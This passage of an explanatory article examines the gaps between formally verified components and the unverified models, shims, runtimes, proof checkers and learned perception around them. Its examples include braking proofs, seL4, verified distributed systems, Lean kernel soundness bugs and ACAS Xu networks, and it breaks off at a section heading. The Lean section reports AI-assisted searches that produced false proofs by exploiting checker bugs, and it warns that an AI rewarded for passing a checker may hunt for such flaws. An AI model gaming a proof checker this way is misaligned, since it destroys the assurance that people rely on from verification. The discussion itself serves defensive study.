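# Assurance gaps between verified and unverified layers of AI systems

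## What a proof about one component says about the whole system

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program, circuit or other engineered part meets a precise description of its required behavior, called the specification. A test compares the part's results with the expected ones for some inputs, while a proof covers every input the specification allows. Proofs about real software are long and tedious, so a separate program, called a proof checker, checks each step against fixed rules of logic.

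A verified component, here, is a part with a machine-checked proof that it meets a stated specification under stated assumptions. Engineers have verified operating-system kernels, cryptographic protocols and control software for drones in this way. A learned component is a part, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training and for which no full specification exists. AI systems can contain verified components, but they also include learned components, cameras, brakes, chips and people, and nobody has a comparable proof about those. An assurance gap opens where the verified and unverified parts meet. For example, a passenger wants to know whether a car will stop, but a proof about one of its components doesn't establish that by itself.

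*What Use is Verified Software?* (Rushby, 2007) points out that a system built on correct programs can fail because the property those programs satisfy is inadequate. A satisfactory system can also contain incorrect programs, if the rest of the system shields them from the circumstances that trigger their faults.

### Every proof starts with "if"

Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give a complete example small enough to read. A car at position x approaches a stop sign at position m with speed v. Its brakes can slow it at a rate b, its engine can accelerate it at a rate of at most A, and its controller makes a new choice at least every ε seconds. In outline, the theorem is:

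If v² ≤ 2b(m − x), v ≥ 0, A ≥ 0 and b > 0, then x ≤ m after any number of control choices.

The "if" part holds the assumptions: the car is not already going too fast to stop, it is not rolling backwards, and the brakes work. The "then" part is the specification, that the car never passes the sign. The controller may brake at any time. It may accelerate only when

2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv),

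which means that enough road would be left to stop even after ε more seconds at full acceleration. More assumptions hide in the equations of motion that link position, speed and acceleration. If the real car doesn't obey those equations, as Fulton and colleagues note, the condition for accelerating is wrong as well.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the general form as

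(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G).

Here m is the model of the system and x is the data used to design it. Ĝ is the property someone proved about them. On the right, w is the real system, e is its real surroundings, and G is the guarantee people want. A is the assumption that connects the two sides, and u stands for m, x, w and e together. A proof checker can establish Ĝ but not A, because it has no access to the road. If A is false, the implication is still true but doesn't establish G, so the car may or may not stop.

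### Where the proof ends

The verification boundary separates what a proof covers from what it assumes. The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the proof to hold of the running system. "Trusted" means only that the proof relies on these things, whether or not they are reliable. *Pre-QED* (2026) lists what the base contains for proofs about programs on RISC-V, an open processor architecture. The theorem has to capture what people meant by "correct", the model of the processor and operating system has to match the real ones, and the proof checker has to be sound, meaning that it accepts only true statements. The checker also depends on its own compiler, operating system and chip, so those are part of the base too.

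*What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the proofs of seL4, a small operating-system kernel that keeps other programs apart from one another. The proofs assume that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on ARM processors and some 1,200 lines of startup code are correct, that the hardware works as the model predicts, and that attached devices don't overwrite the kernel's memory. The maintainers separately name two assumptions of a different kind, that the logic is consistent and that the checker has checked this proof correctly, but they advise anyone who is worried to worry about the listed items instead. The project's defect record supports this advice. It shows no functional-correctness defects in the 10,000 verified lines since 2009, and small defects in every class of unverified code around them.

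People can move the boundary between what is proved and what is assumed. The journal paper on the kernel, *seL4*, assumed a correct compiler, but on some processors an automatic tool now verifies the compiled code, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted. *Granite* (2026) does something similar for hardware. It uses a machine-checked proof to replace the detailed processor design in the trusted computing base with a contract of about 700 lines, which describes what the processor computes and what information it may leak. Combining this proof with one about the software can remove the contract from the trusted base too, but the models of the memory and the outside world remain.

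Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that an AI model can generate proofs and programs without anyone having to trust it, provided a small, trustworthy checker validates what it produces. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) have already used this approach for proofs in *ScenicProver*. They had Claude Code, an AI programming tool, write the proofs for a drone in a few minutes, whereas similar proofs had taken significant time to write by hand. The proof checker Lean 4 checked both sets. Proofs are becoming easier to produce, so more and more of the remaining risk will probably lie in the specifications and models, which no checker can compare with the world.

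### Chaining proofs with contracts

Nobody can verify a whole car in one go, so engineers split it up. Each component gets a contract, a pair of statements: what the component assumes about its inputs and surroundings, and what it guarantees in return. If A's guarantee implies B's assumption, the two proofs chain. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, describe the simplest version of this assume-guarantee rule:

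- Component M₁ has property P whenever assumption A holds.
- Component M₂, the rest of the system, makes A hold.
- Therefore M₁ and M₂ together have property P.

One component's guarantee must imply the assumption made by the next. A distance sensor with a guaranteed error of at most 2 m can feed a controller that assumes an error of at most 5 m. If the sensor guaranteed 5 m and the controller assumed 2 m, each could still meet its own contract, but the two contracts could not be combined. More involved rules cover loops, which matter because braking changes what the camera records next. An open-loop property concerns one run of a component. A closed-loop property, such as "the car does not crash", concerns the component and its surroundings acting on each other over time.

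Păsăreanu and colleagues apply the rule to a car at a traffic light. An engineer can hope to prove a contract for the brakes and the vehicle: if the input is "red", the speed reaches zero within three seconds. The engineer must also show that the neural network outputs "red" whenever the light is red. For this step, the researchers propose grouping training images that lie close together and share a label, then proving that the network gives the same label to every possible input within a certain radius of each group's centre. The proof covers only the regions where it succeeds, so the car also needs a run-time monitor, which checks the system in operation, to catch inputs outside those regions.

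The harder problem is that "the light is red" and "there is a pedestrian ahead" are not mathematical statements about pixels. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) notes that the dictionary definition of a pedestrian, "a person going on foot", leaves out people in wheelchairs. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" would include them, but a formal specification would still need a rule that sorts every possible image into those with a person and those without. Networks are trained for this task because no one has such a rule. The white paper concludes that the training data has to count as part of the specification. But the data is a finite list of examples, while the assumption in a proof has to hold for all cases.

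In practice, engineers therefore state requirements for a learned component as rates. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) is a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough, for the learned part of an emergency brake for pedestrians. It requires 93% accuracy within 80 m, a miss rate of no more than 7% within 50 m, and a position within 50 cm of the true one. These targets are sensible and measurable, but a network can meet the miss-rate requirement and still miss 7 pedestrians in 100. The camera takes many images of the same person, which helps, though a network that misses someone in one image is probably more likely to miss them in the next.

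### A braking car, worked through

A car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and its brakes slow it at 5 m/s² after a delay of half a second. It covers 10 m during the delay and then needs v²/2b = 400/10 = 40 m to stop, a total of 50 m. A controller that orders full braking once the obstacle is 50 m away provably stops the car just in time. The stop-sign condition gives the same minimum distance when v = 20, b = 5, ε = 0.5 and, because the car holds its speed, A = 0.

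The proof assumes that the controller receives the true distance. Now let a neural network estimate the distance from camera images, and let it read 10 m too high. When its output is 50 m, the obstacle is really 40 m away. The controller orders braking at that point, the delay uses up 10 m, and 30 m remain. The speed at the obstacle follows from

v² = 20² − 2 · 5 · 30 = 100,

so the car hits it at 10 m/s, or 36 km/h. No step of the proof was wrong. The controller did exactly what its specification requires for the input it received.

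Adding a margin can repair the proof. If the controller brakes at a reading of 60 m instead of 50 m, the proof holds again, but people have to trust the weaker assumption that the estimate never exceeds the true distance by more than 10 m. If the estimate is 12 m too high, the car hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s. A larger margin tolerates larger errors but makes the car brake for things that are still far away, and no margin helps if the network fails to detect an obstacle at all.

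That bound comes from samples. If 3,000 independent test images contain no error above 10 m, one can say with 95% confidence that such errors occur in fewer than about 1 image in 1,000, as long as the road looks like the test set. A car that takes ten readings a second takes 36,000 an hour. Most of those readings don't matter, because nothing is in the way, but the bound still allows up to about 36 such errors an hour on average.

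Conformance is the claim that a real component behaves as its contract requires, and there is some evidence on what happens when it fails. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) simulated cruise controllers that would be safe with perfect perception, and collected 45 scenarios in which learned perception made them unsafe. They then corrected the perception estimates at run time using perception contracts, which are error bounds fitted to what the controller needs. This kept 33 of the 45 scenarios safe. They attribute the other 12 to bounds that were learned from data and didn't fully hold for the network.

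Vin and colleagues built a full assurance argument for a system close to the braking example. Their simulated car has a radar and a laser sensor, each with a manufacturer's error bound that applies only in certain conditions, and a camera with no guarantee. The system takes the median of the three readings. They proved in Lean that if the radar and laser readings are both within the bound, the median is too, whatever the camera's output. They also proved that the safety filter orders full braking when the measured distance is too short, but they assumed that full braking slows the car enough at least 99% of the time. Both sensor guarantees applied in 35% of the simulated conditions, so the eight hours of testing could go entirely to the other 65%.

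The result was a probability of at least 94.59% that the car keeps its distance, against 91.55% from testing the system as a single block for the same time. The proofs clearly earned their keep, since the combined method did better in 15 minutes than block testing did in eight hours. Still, the proved filter works in every case and the car as a whole is at 94.59%, in a simulator. (How such figures combine across layers needs a treatment of its own.)

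A bound on distance can also be the wrong contract. Different sensors had detected the pedestrian killed by an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, according to *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022). The vehicle could not predict her path because the perception software failed to assign her one consistent object class, which even a perfect distance reading would not have supplied.

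### How assumptions fail

Learned perception is only one place where an assumption can turn out false. The cases to come involve five routes:

- The world model, the mathematical description of the environment against which people prove safety, can be wrong: on a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the car above hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s even with a perfect distance reading.
- An assumption about the environment can go unstated, as it did in the braking example, which works only if the obstacle stands still and comes into view at least 50 m ahead.
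- A side channel, a physical or timing effect that the formal model leaves out, can carry information; seL4's proof of confidentiality assumes that its hardware model captures every such channel, and the maintainers add, "We know this not to be the case".
- Hardware can fail, for instance when a cosmic ray changes a value in memory, and a correct program then computes a wrong result.
- A human operator may not do what the proof counts on, such as taking the wheel in time.

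Published proofs mention some of these assumptions more often than others. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and run-time checking. Modelling made up 53.8% of the labels they assigned and sensing and perception 8.5%, with human behaviour among the rarest. They excluded research on human interaction and on security, which partly explains why assumptions about human behaviour were scarce. The exclusions don't explain the low share for perception, which was in scope, though some papers may have included it in a broader model.

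Each of the nine cases below pairs something that people have proved, or propose to prove, with something they have not, and each has a public record clear enough to identify the assumption that connects the two. Together they cover all five routes. Some are failures that happened, and others are assumptions that could fail. Cases chosen this way can show how verified systems go wrong, but not how often. They start with conventional verified software, where the boundary is easiest to find because the verified part has no neural network in it.

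## Bugs found around formally verified software

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three distributed systems that had machine-checked proofs. Four researchers spent more than eight months looking for them. The proofs were meant to prevent mistakes in the systems' complicated core protocols, and none of the 16 bugs was a mistake of that kind.

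A distributed system runs on several computers that exchange messages, usually so that the service keeps running when one of them crashes. The computers have to agree on what happened and in which order, and protocols for this are hard to program correctly. IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar are verified research prototypes. IronFleet implements MultiPaxos and Verdi implements Raft, two protocols that make a group of servers behave like a single one. Chapar is a data store with a weaker guarantee called causal consistency, which means that nobody should see an effect before its cause.

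Besides the specification, each system has an unproved, handwritten shim layer that connects the proved code to the network and the disk, and unproved tools that run the verifier and report its result.

The researchers read the code and documentation, guessed what might be missing, and tested their guesses. They ran the servers under a fuzzer, a program that generates unusual inputs and events, such as packets that arrive twice or system calls that fail. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others, and they also checked for bugs known from unverified systems. The study excluded the operating system, the hardware and the reasoning core of the verifier, so it is no evidence that those parts are free of bugs.

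Eleven of the bugs were in shim layers, three in verification tools and two in specifications. Nine of the shim bugs could make a server crash or hang.

### Half a request, and a packet that arrived twice

Verdi's clients send requests over TCP, which delivers a stream of bytes rather than separate messages, so each read by the server returns whatever has arrived so far. Verdi's developers had assumed that one read returns a whole request. If only part of a request had arrived, the server tried to decode that part and crashed. The fix is to collect bytes until the request is complete. More proofs about Raft would not have found this bug, because they start after the server has received a request.

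The bug in Chapar takes four steps to show:

1. Client A sets "key" to "NA", and then to "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and sets "key-effect" to "Reply".
3. The network delivers A's old "NA" update a second time, and a server applies it again.
4. Client C reads "Reply" and then "NA", so C sees the reply but not the request that caused it.

Chapar's servers apply an update only if everything it depends on has already arrived. An old update passes this check easily because its dependencies arrived long ago. The algorithm assumes a reliable network, but the servers exchange updates over UDP, which can drop packets or deliver them twice. The developers replied that causal consistency holds if the network has the properties written into their model. That is true, but those properties were an assumption, like the working brakes in the stop-sign theorem, and nothing in the system ensured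 them.

Verdi's shim layer deleted the old copy of its data before it had safely written the new one to disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data.

One crash happened inside code that a tool had generated from the verified program. A function in Verdi lists the log entries that a slow server has missed, calling itself once for each entry. When a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of stack memory and crashed the leader, the server that coordinates the others. The proof covered which list the function returns but not how much memory it needs. This is probably the most instructive of the 16 bugs, because it shows that even within the same few lines of code, some properties can be verified and others not.

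### When the verifier approves everything

The bugs in tools and specifications never made a server misbehave, but they weakened the proofs. IronFleet's build tool read only the first message in the verifier's output, which gave the number of errors. A prover crash didn't count as an error and appeared in a later message, so the build tool reported success after a crash, even for a program that asserted something false. This could happen in practice because the IronFleet package combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, and the prover failed to run.

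IronFleet's specification also didn't require servers to recognise repeated requests. A client that gets no answer sends its request again, so a server that doesn't recognise the repeat might add two to a counter when asked to add one. IronFleet's servers do recognise repeats, but when the researchers changed seven lines to switch this off, the program still passed verification. The developers said they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't include handling repeats. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. The omission wouldn't give users of the original program a wrong result, but a later programmer could break the handling of repeats without any warning from the verifier.

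### What the proofs prevented

Fonseca and colleagues looked at how much verification had helped by reviewing a year of bug reports for four unverified systems: LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. The researchers warn against comparing totals, since the unverified systems have far more features and users, and their bugs came from public reports instead of a deliberate search. Still, the protocols are where most people would expect mistakes, and a long search found no protocol bugs in the verified systems. IronFleet, the verified system with the fewest unverified components, also had no shim bugs.

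Redundancy explains part of this. A single coding mistake can cause a bug in a shim layer, but a verified part breaks its intended property only if the code contains a mistake and the specification or the verifier contains another that hides that particular mistake.

A similar pattern had already appeared in compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a processor. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its translation preserves the meaning of the program. In 2011 Yang and colleagues tested 11 compilers, including CompCert, using Csmith, a generator of random C programs. They found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert, according to Fonseca and colleagues. None were in the verified optimisation passes, according to kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, but the unverified front end did have bugs, so a user of the whole compiler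 could still get a wrong program.

### Testing what a proof assumes

If bugs cluster where proved code meets unproved code, testers can concentrate there. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit called PK to do this. Some of its programs connect directly to Verdi's shim layer, with the proved code removed, and check the proofs' assumptions that messages arrive intact and that the log survives a restart. PK also includes a fuzzer that reorders and duplicates packets, interrupts disk writes and makes system calls fail, as a real operating system or network may do.

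Specifications can't be run, so PK tests them by breaking the program, either disabling statements or changing conditions, and then verifying it again. If the broken program still passes, the specification may be missing something. On three functions in IronFleet, this random search took on average 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts to find a change that disabled the handling of repeated requests but still passed verification. A person has to choose the functions, so the method works best for someone who already suspects a gap. PK's test for the verification tools is much simpler. It runs them under conditions where verification should fail and checks that it does.

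The PK toolkit detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It misses the stack overflow, a Chapar example whose assertion could never fail, and a fault that made an interrupted verifier report success. The researchers built PK after finding the bugs, so this result doesn't estimate how many unknown bugs it would catch in another system. Even so, the approach lets testers concentrate on a few hundred lines of interface code instead of tens of thousands of lines.

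### A compression library proved by AI agents

The proof checker Lean is also a programming language, so people can write a program and prove theorems about it in the same place. In 2026 ten AI agents used it to write and prove lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib. One of its main theorems, in outline, is:

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data, for any data smaller than 1 gigabyte and any compression level.

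The theorem rules out corrupted data when lean-zip decompresses something it compressed itself. Two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy the theorem, so lean-zip needs further proofs about the compression format, and it has some. The theorem also doesn't cover a file that an attacker built by hand, because the compressor didn't produce it.

The kirancodes.me experiment searched for such files using a version of lean-zip with the theorems and documentation removed, so that Claude, the AI agent doing the testing, wouldn't give up on code it knew to be verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with tools that detect memory errors, and wrote 48 files by hand that imitated known attacks on zlib. After 105,823,818 runs, it had found no memory fault in lean-zip's own Lean code, but it had found one in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean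 program relies on, and a crash in lean-zip's archive parser.

The runtime fault is a matter of arithmetic. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes of memory. It does the sum in 64-bit numbers, which start again from zero at 2⁶⁴. For n = 2⁶⁴ − 1,

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps round to 23.

The program then has 23 bytes of space but can read an enormous number of bytes into it. A 156-byte ZIP file can trigger this by stating a false size in its header. Every version of Lean 4 up to that point had the fault. No theorem about compression could have revealed it, because the fault was in the runtime, which all Lean programs rely on without proof that it is correct.

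Nobody had proved anything about lean-zip's parser, which crashes because it tries to allocate as much memory as the header specifies, even if that is several exabytes. The ordinary unzip program first checks the specified size against the size of the file.

It is less clear how much the proofs contributed to the clean result. The tools looked mainly for crashes and memory errors, and Lean prevents most memory errors even in programs without proofs. All 105 million runs might have missed a function that returned the wrong bytes without crashing. The theorem rules out that error for data that lean-zip compressed itself, so the proof and the fuzzing covered largely different risks.

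### A dispute over what counts as verified

With lean-zip, anyone can see which files have theorems. The boundary was harder to see in libcrux, a partly verified cryptographic library from the company Cryspen, and in the related library hpke-rs. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, describes thirteen vulnerabilities in the two, and places nine in unverified code and four in verified specifications and proofs. (Kobeissi calls the company CE Labs.)

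Some of the nine bugs were serious. In one, byte order was inconsistent between versions of the code for different processors, which caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another was in hpke-rs, which used a 32-bit counter to supply a fresh number for each encrypted message. After about 4.3 billion messages, the counter would return to zero and reuse old numbers, which lets an attacker forge messages with some ciphers.

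The four vulnerabilities inside the boundary are more direct evidence of how much a proof guarantees. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, a post from Kobeissi's company, explains three of them, all in ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on secret keys that is meant to resist quantum computers. ML-KEM shrinks numbers to d bits and later expands them, and the expansion involves dividing by 2ᵈ and rounding. Rounding a division by N requires adding N/2 before dividing, so the specification should have added 2ᵈ⁻¹. It added 1664 instead, which is right for a neighbouring function that divides by 3329. With d = 1, expanding zero should give zero, but the specification gives 1664/2 = 832.

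The running code used the correct formula and was also correct where the specification left out a step that converts numbers from one representation to another. In the third case, a lemma falsely stated that values read from 12 bits always fit into one bit, and the proof checker did not reject it.

The proof checker reported no error because the default build settings accepted the claims in slow modules without proof. Symbolic Software found no automated process in the repository that changed this default. The library's status file still listed "yes" under correctness for the module with the false lemma. Trying to finish the proofs would have exposed the two specification errors, because the code and the specification compute different things and a sound checker could not have proved them equal. Symbolic Software is therefore wrong, for these two errors, to argue that completed proofs would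 only have shown the code correct against a wrong definition.

Cryspen replied to the earlier findings before Symbolic Software published these three. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) argues that verification removes whole classes of error from large parts of a library so that reviewers can concentrate on the rest, and that it was never a promise of bug-free software. The record of HACL*, an older library that Bhargavan also worked on, supports this. HACL* has 135,000 lines of code generated from verified sources, and Firefox and Linux use it. In nine years, the team twice found errors in specifications, while users more often found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code.

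Bhargavan also says that libcrux is young and still in pre-release, and that its repository documents what is proved for each part. One of the reported bugs was in a fallback for particular processors, and another was in an unverified wrapper. Bhargavan takes personal responsibility for the fallback. Symbolic Software objects that the reply covered only two of the six vulnerabilities then public and left out the repeating counter.

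Bhargavan wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". This is still true of the three ML-KEM errors if "code" means the program that runs, because its output was correct. The reply also says that all the code must pass verification before any change is merged, which is harder to defend. If Symbolic Software describes the build settings correctly, that verification accepted some claims without checking them. Users could not tell from the status file whether the module's proofs had been checked or skipped.

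Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic code, and reports that, in handling them, the two projects differed in how systematically they documented the boundary between verified and unverified code, whether they ran the proofs automatically, and how clearly they told users what the proofs covered. These are ordinary engineering habits that take little work compared with writing the proofs.

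### Bugs in the proof checker

A small program called the kernel, unrelated to an operating-system kernel, decides whether a Lean proof is valid. People rely on it more now that AI writes many of the proofs. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) had AI systems prove cryptographic code correct, and argued in May that AI output "cannot compromise soundness" because the kernel checks every proof. That is true only if the kernel is sound, and within three months people using AI had found several ways to make it accept false theorems, any one of which can be used to prove anything.

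On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, produced with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove the famous Collatz conjecture. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, attributes the result to a bug in Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs. Lean users can define data types with parameters and nest one type inside another. To check a nested definition, the kernel replaces the inner type with a simpler stand-in. If the inner type never used one of its parameters, the parameter disappeared from the stand-in and the kernel never checked it. Someone could put a malformed expression in that parameter and derive a contradiction from it. Lean's normal input process catches such expressions, so the exploit worked only for a program that passed the definition directly to the kernel.

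On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after the report, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) dates the corrected release to the same day.

The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language. nanoda didn't have the official kernel's bug and should have rejected the proof, but the old version had a different bug. The proof exploited both. It used the spot that the official kernel never inspected to hide an expression that the old nanoda accepted. The nanoda bug had been discovered only shortly before. According to de Moura, Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the bug report. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied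 that part of the design. Using several checkers helps only as far as their bugs differ, and an AI system searching for a proof that passes can look for bugs in all of them at once.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) covers another bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol just before the Collatz file appeared. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists several more fixes from early August. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more bugs, which he had found with the company's internal models, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) contains the fixes. The table shows five of the bugs.

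| What failed | Fix released (2026) | What other checks did |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel allowed stray variables in some definitions | 22 July | Lean's recommended tool for untrusted proofs was immune |
| The kernel skipped an unused parameter (the Collatz file) | 28 July | An outdated nanoda accepted the proof; lean4lean had the same bug |
| Stored results made the kernel's answers depend on earlier questions | 21 August | nanoda rejected the false proofs |
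| The kernel misjudged whether some expressions were propositions | 21 August | nanoda accepted the false proof; lean4lean probably lacks the bug |
| A 32-bit counter overflowed and corrupted memory | 21 August | Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime were immune |

The bug with stored results arose from steps that each look reasonable. The kernel often has to decide whether two expressions are equal. Its test never accepts unequal expressions as equal, but it sometimes fails to recognise equal ones. The kernel stored each positive answer and combined them, so if it had found that a equals b and b equals c, it concluded that a equals c. Its answer for a and c could therefore change from "no" to "yes", depending on what it had compared in between. A carefully built input exploited this change to derive a contradiction.

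In another case, the weak point was compiled code. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a Lean function that extracts part of a text. Given an extremely distant position, the function should return nothing according to its logical definition, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Trail of Bits used this mismatch to write a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's kernel was not at fault. The "proof" needs an option that lets compiled code settle a proof step, and Lean lists that option among the proof's assumptions, where a careful reader will see it. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining mismatch within five days.

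Theorems that people proved in Lean before these bugs were found are very probably fine. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) notes that Selsam's three bugs need deliberately constructed input, so they matter for proofs from an untrusted source but not for people checking their own work. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, is stricter about the Collatz bug and says that anyone who relies on Lean for security-critical verification should recheck existing proofs with a corrected kernel. Rechecking takes little effort, so there is little reason not to do it.

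Proofs by AI systems need more care because a system rewarded for passing the checker is in effect an untrusted source. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes tests to run on AI-generated Lean code before relying on it. By mid-November, nobody had run them systematically on the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI had released the month before, about 45% of which came with Lean code. Such tests matter because some proofs are now too long for people to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in roughly 17 million lines of Lean. The organisation that develops Lean ran the proof through the checker and declared "full confidence" in it a day after the announcement.

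The developers have since applied verification to the checker itself. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) presents con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. The proof shows that con-leche can't accept a contradiction, provided that set theory is free of contradictions and the compiled program does what its source code describes. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds. The official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, so relying on that proof still requires some trust in the official kernel. De Moura expects any remaining soundness bugs to be mostly in Lean's compiler or runtime, so the developers also ship a Rust translation of con-leche, which relies on a different compiler and runtime.

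## Aircraft collision avoidance: proved network properties and mid-air collisions

People can also prove properties of a neural network if it is small enough. The standard example comes from ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn away from another aircraft. In 2017, researchers proved that experimental networks for ACAS Xu output sensible advice in several kinds of encounter. In 2022, other researchers found that the networks can turn an unmanned aircraft into the path of another aircraft it would otherwise have missed. Both results are correct. They don't conflict because the proofs covered single outputs, and the collisions develop over about a minute, through a series of outputs.

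### A table compressed into 45 networks

Large commercial aircraft must carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. ACAS X is its planned replacement, and ACAS Xu is the variant for unmanned aircraft. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe how engineers generate the decision table for such a system. They divide all encounters into a grid of states and give each advisory a in each state s a score Q, which they update repeatedly with the rule

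Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′).

R is a reward that penalises near-collisions and unnecessary alerts, and T is the probability that the encounter moves from state s to state s′. The sum runs over all next states, the maximum is over the next advisory, and the factor γ makes the calculation converge. The best advisory is the one with the highest score. Because the scores are averages that weigh safety against unnecessary alerts, even the table does not guarantee that the aircraft stay apart.

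The table is also too big for the memory of current flight computers. Even after engineers shrank it by a factor of about 180, it takes more than 2 GB, while a current flight management computer has 512 MB, according to Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to approximate the table in less than 3 MB.

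Seven inputs describe an encounter: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading relative to the drone's, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft are no longer separated vertically, and the previous advisory. The five advisories are "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is needed, and weak turns of 1.5 degrees a second or strong turns of 3 degrees a second, to the left or right. Five possible previous advisories and nine values for the vertical time give 45 combinations, each with its own network. A network takes the other five inputs, passes them through six layers of 50 neurons and outputs a score for each advisory. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

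### Proofs about one output at a time

Each neuron passes on its input if the input is positive (the neuron is "on") and outputs zero otherwise. If we fix which neurons are on, the network is a linear function that standard methods can analyze. But 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations, too many to check one by one. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a program that searches a region of inputs for one that violates a given property, and tries both states of a neuron only when it has to. If the search ends without finding a violation, the property holds for every input in the region, provided that rounding errors in the program's arithmetic did not affect the result.

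They tested ten properties. The third concerns two aircraft flying almost straight at each other:

If 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

Here ρ is the distance to the intruder in feet, θ is its direction and ψ is its relative heading, both in radians, and the speeds are in feet per second. The property means that when an intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching, the network outputs a turn. It held on all 42 networks tested.

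The second property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory when the intruder is far away and much slower, failed on 35 of 36 networks. Katz and colleagues judged these failures acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so in effect they kept the networks and dropped the requirement. The eighth property failed on the only network it applied to, at an input where the network's output differed from the table's, and they planned to retrain that network. The program ran out of time on the seventh property.

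A failed verification can mean that one input violates the property or that a whole region of inputs does. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) proposes counting the violations. In the paper's small demonstration network, 87.7% of the inputs violated the property, but an ordinary verifier would have given the same verdict if only one had.

These properties became a standard test for network verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes them as 186 pairs of a network and a property, each with a time limit of 116 seconds. The original runs took from seconds to days.

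### Why a correct output may not help

ACAS Xu is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally with no vertical separation left. (The word "collision" below has this meaning.) The third property covers aircraft at most 1,800 ft apart that approach each other at 1,940 ft/s or more, so they meet within 1,800/1,940 = 0.93 seconds. A strong turn is 0.052 radians a second, and in that time it moves the drone sideways by about

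½ · 980 · 0.052 · 0.93² ≈ 22 ft.

If the aircraft are at the same height, they will come within 500 ft of each other whatever the network outputs. The drone would have to start turning more than four seconds before they meet to gain 500 ft of separation. The networks provably output a turn in all of these encounters, but those at equal height still end in a collision.

The networks also run once a second, and each advisory changes the next inputs and which network runs next. A series of turns that each look reasonable can still lead to a collision. Julian and Kochenderfer call properties like the ten above "only sanity checks".

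A well-chosen open-loop property can guarantee closed-loop safety if a theorem links the two. With the stop-sign theorem, for example, an engineer only has to check each decision to accelerate, and the theorem covers the rest of the drive. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) applies this idea to networks that give climb and descent advisories. It starts from an earlier proof of which advisories are safe and checks whether the networks give only those. They did for "do not climb" and "do not descend", with no time limit on the guarantee. In another case, a network that had told the pilot to climb could unsafely switch to ordering a descent. None of the ten ACAS Xu properties has such a theorem.

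### Running encounters backwards

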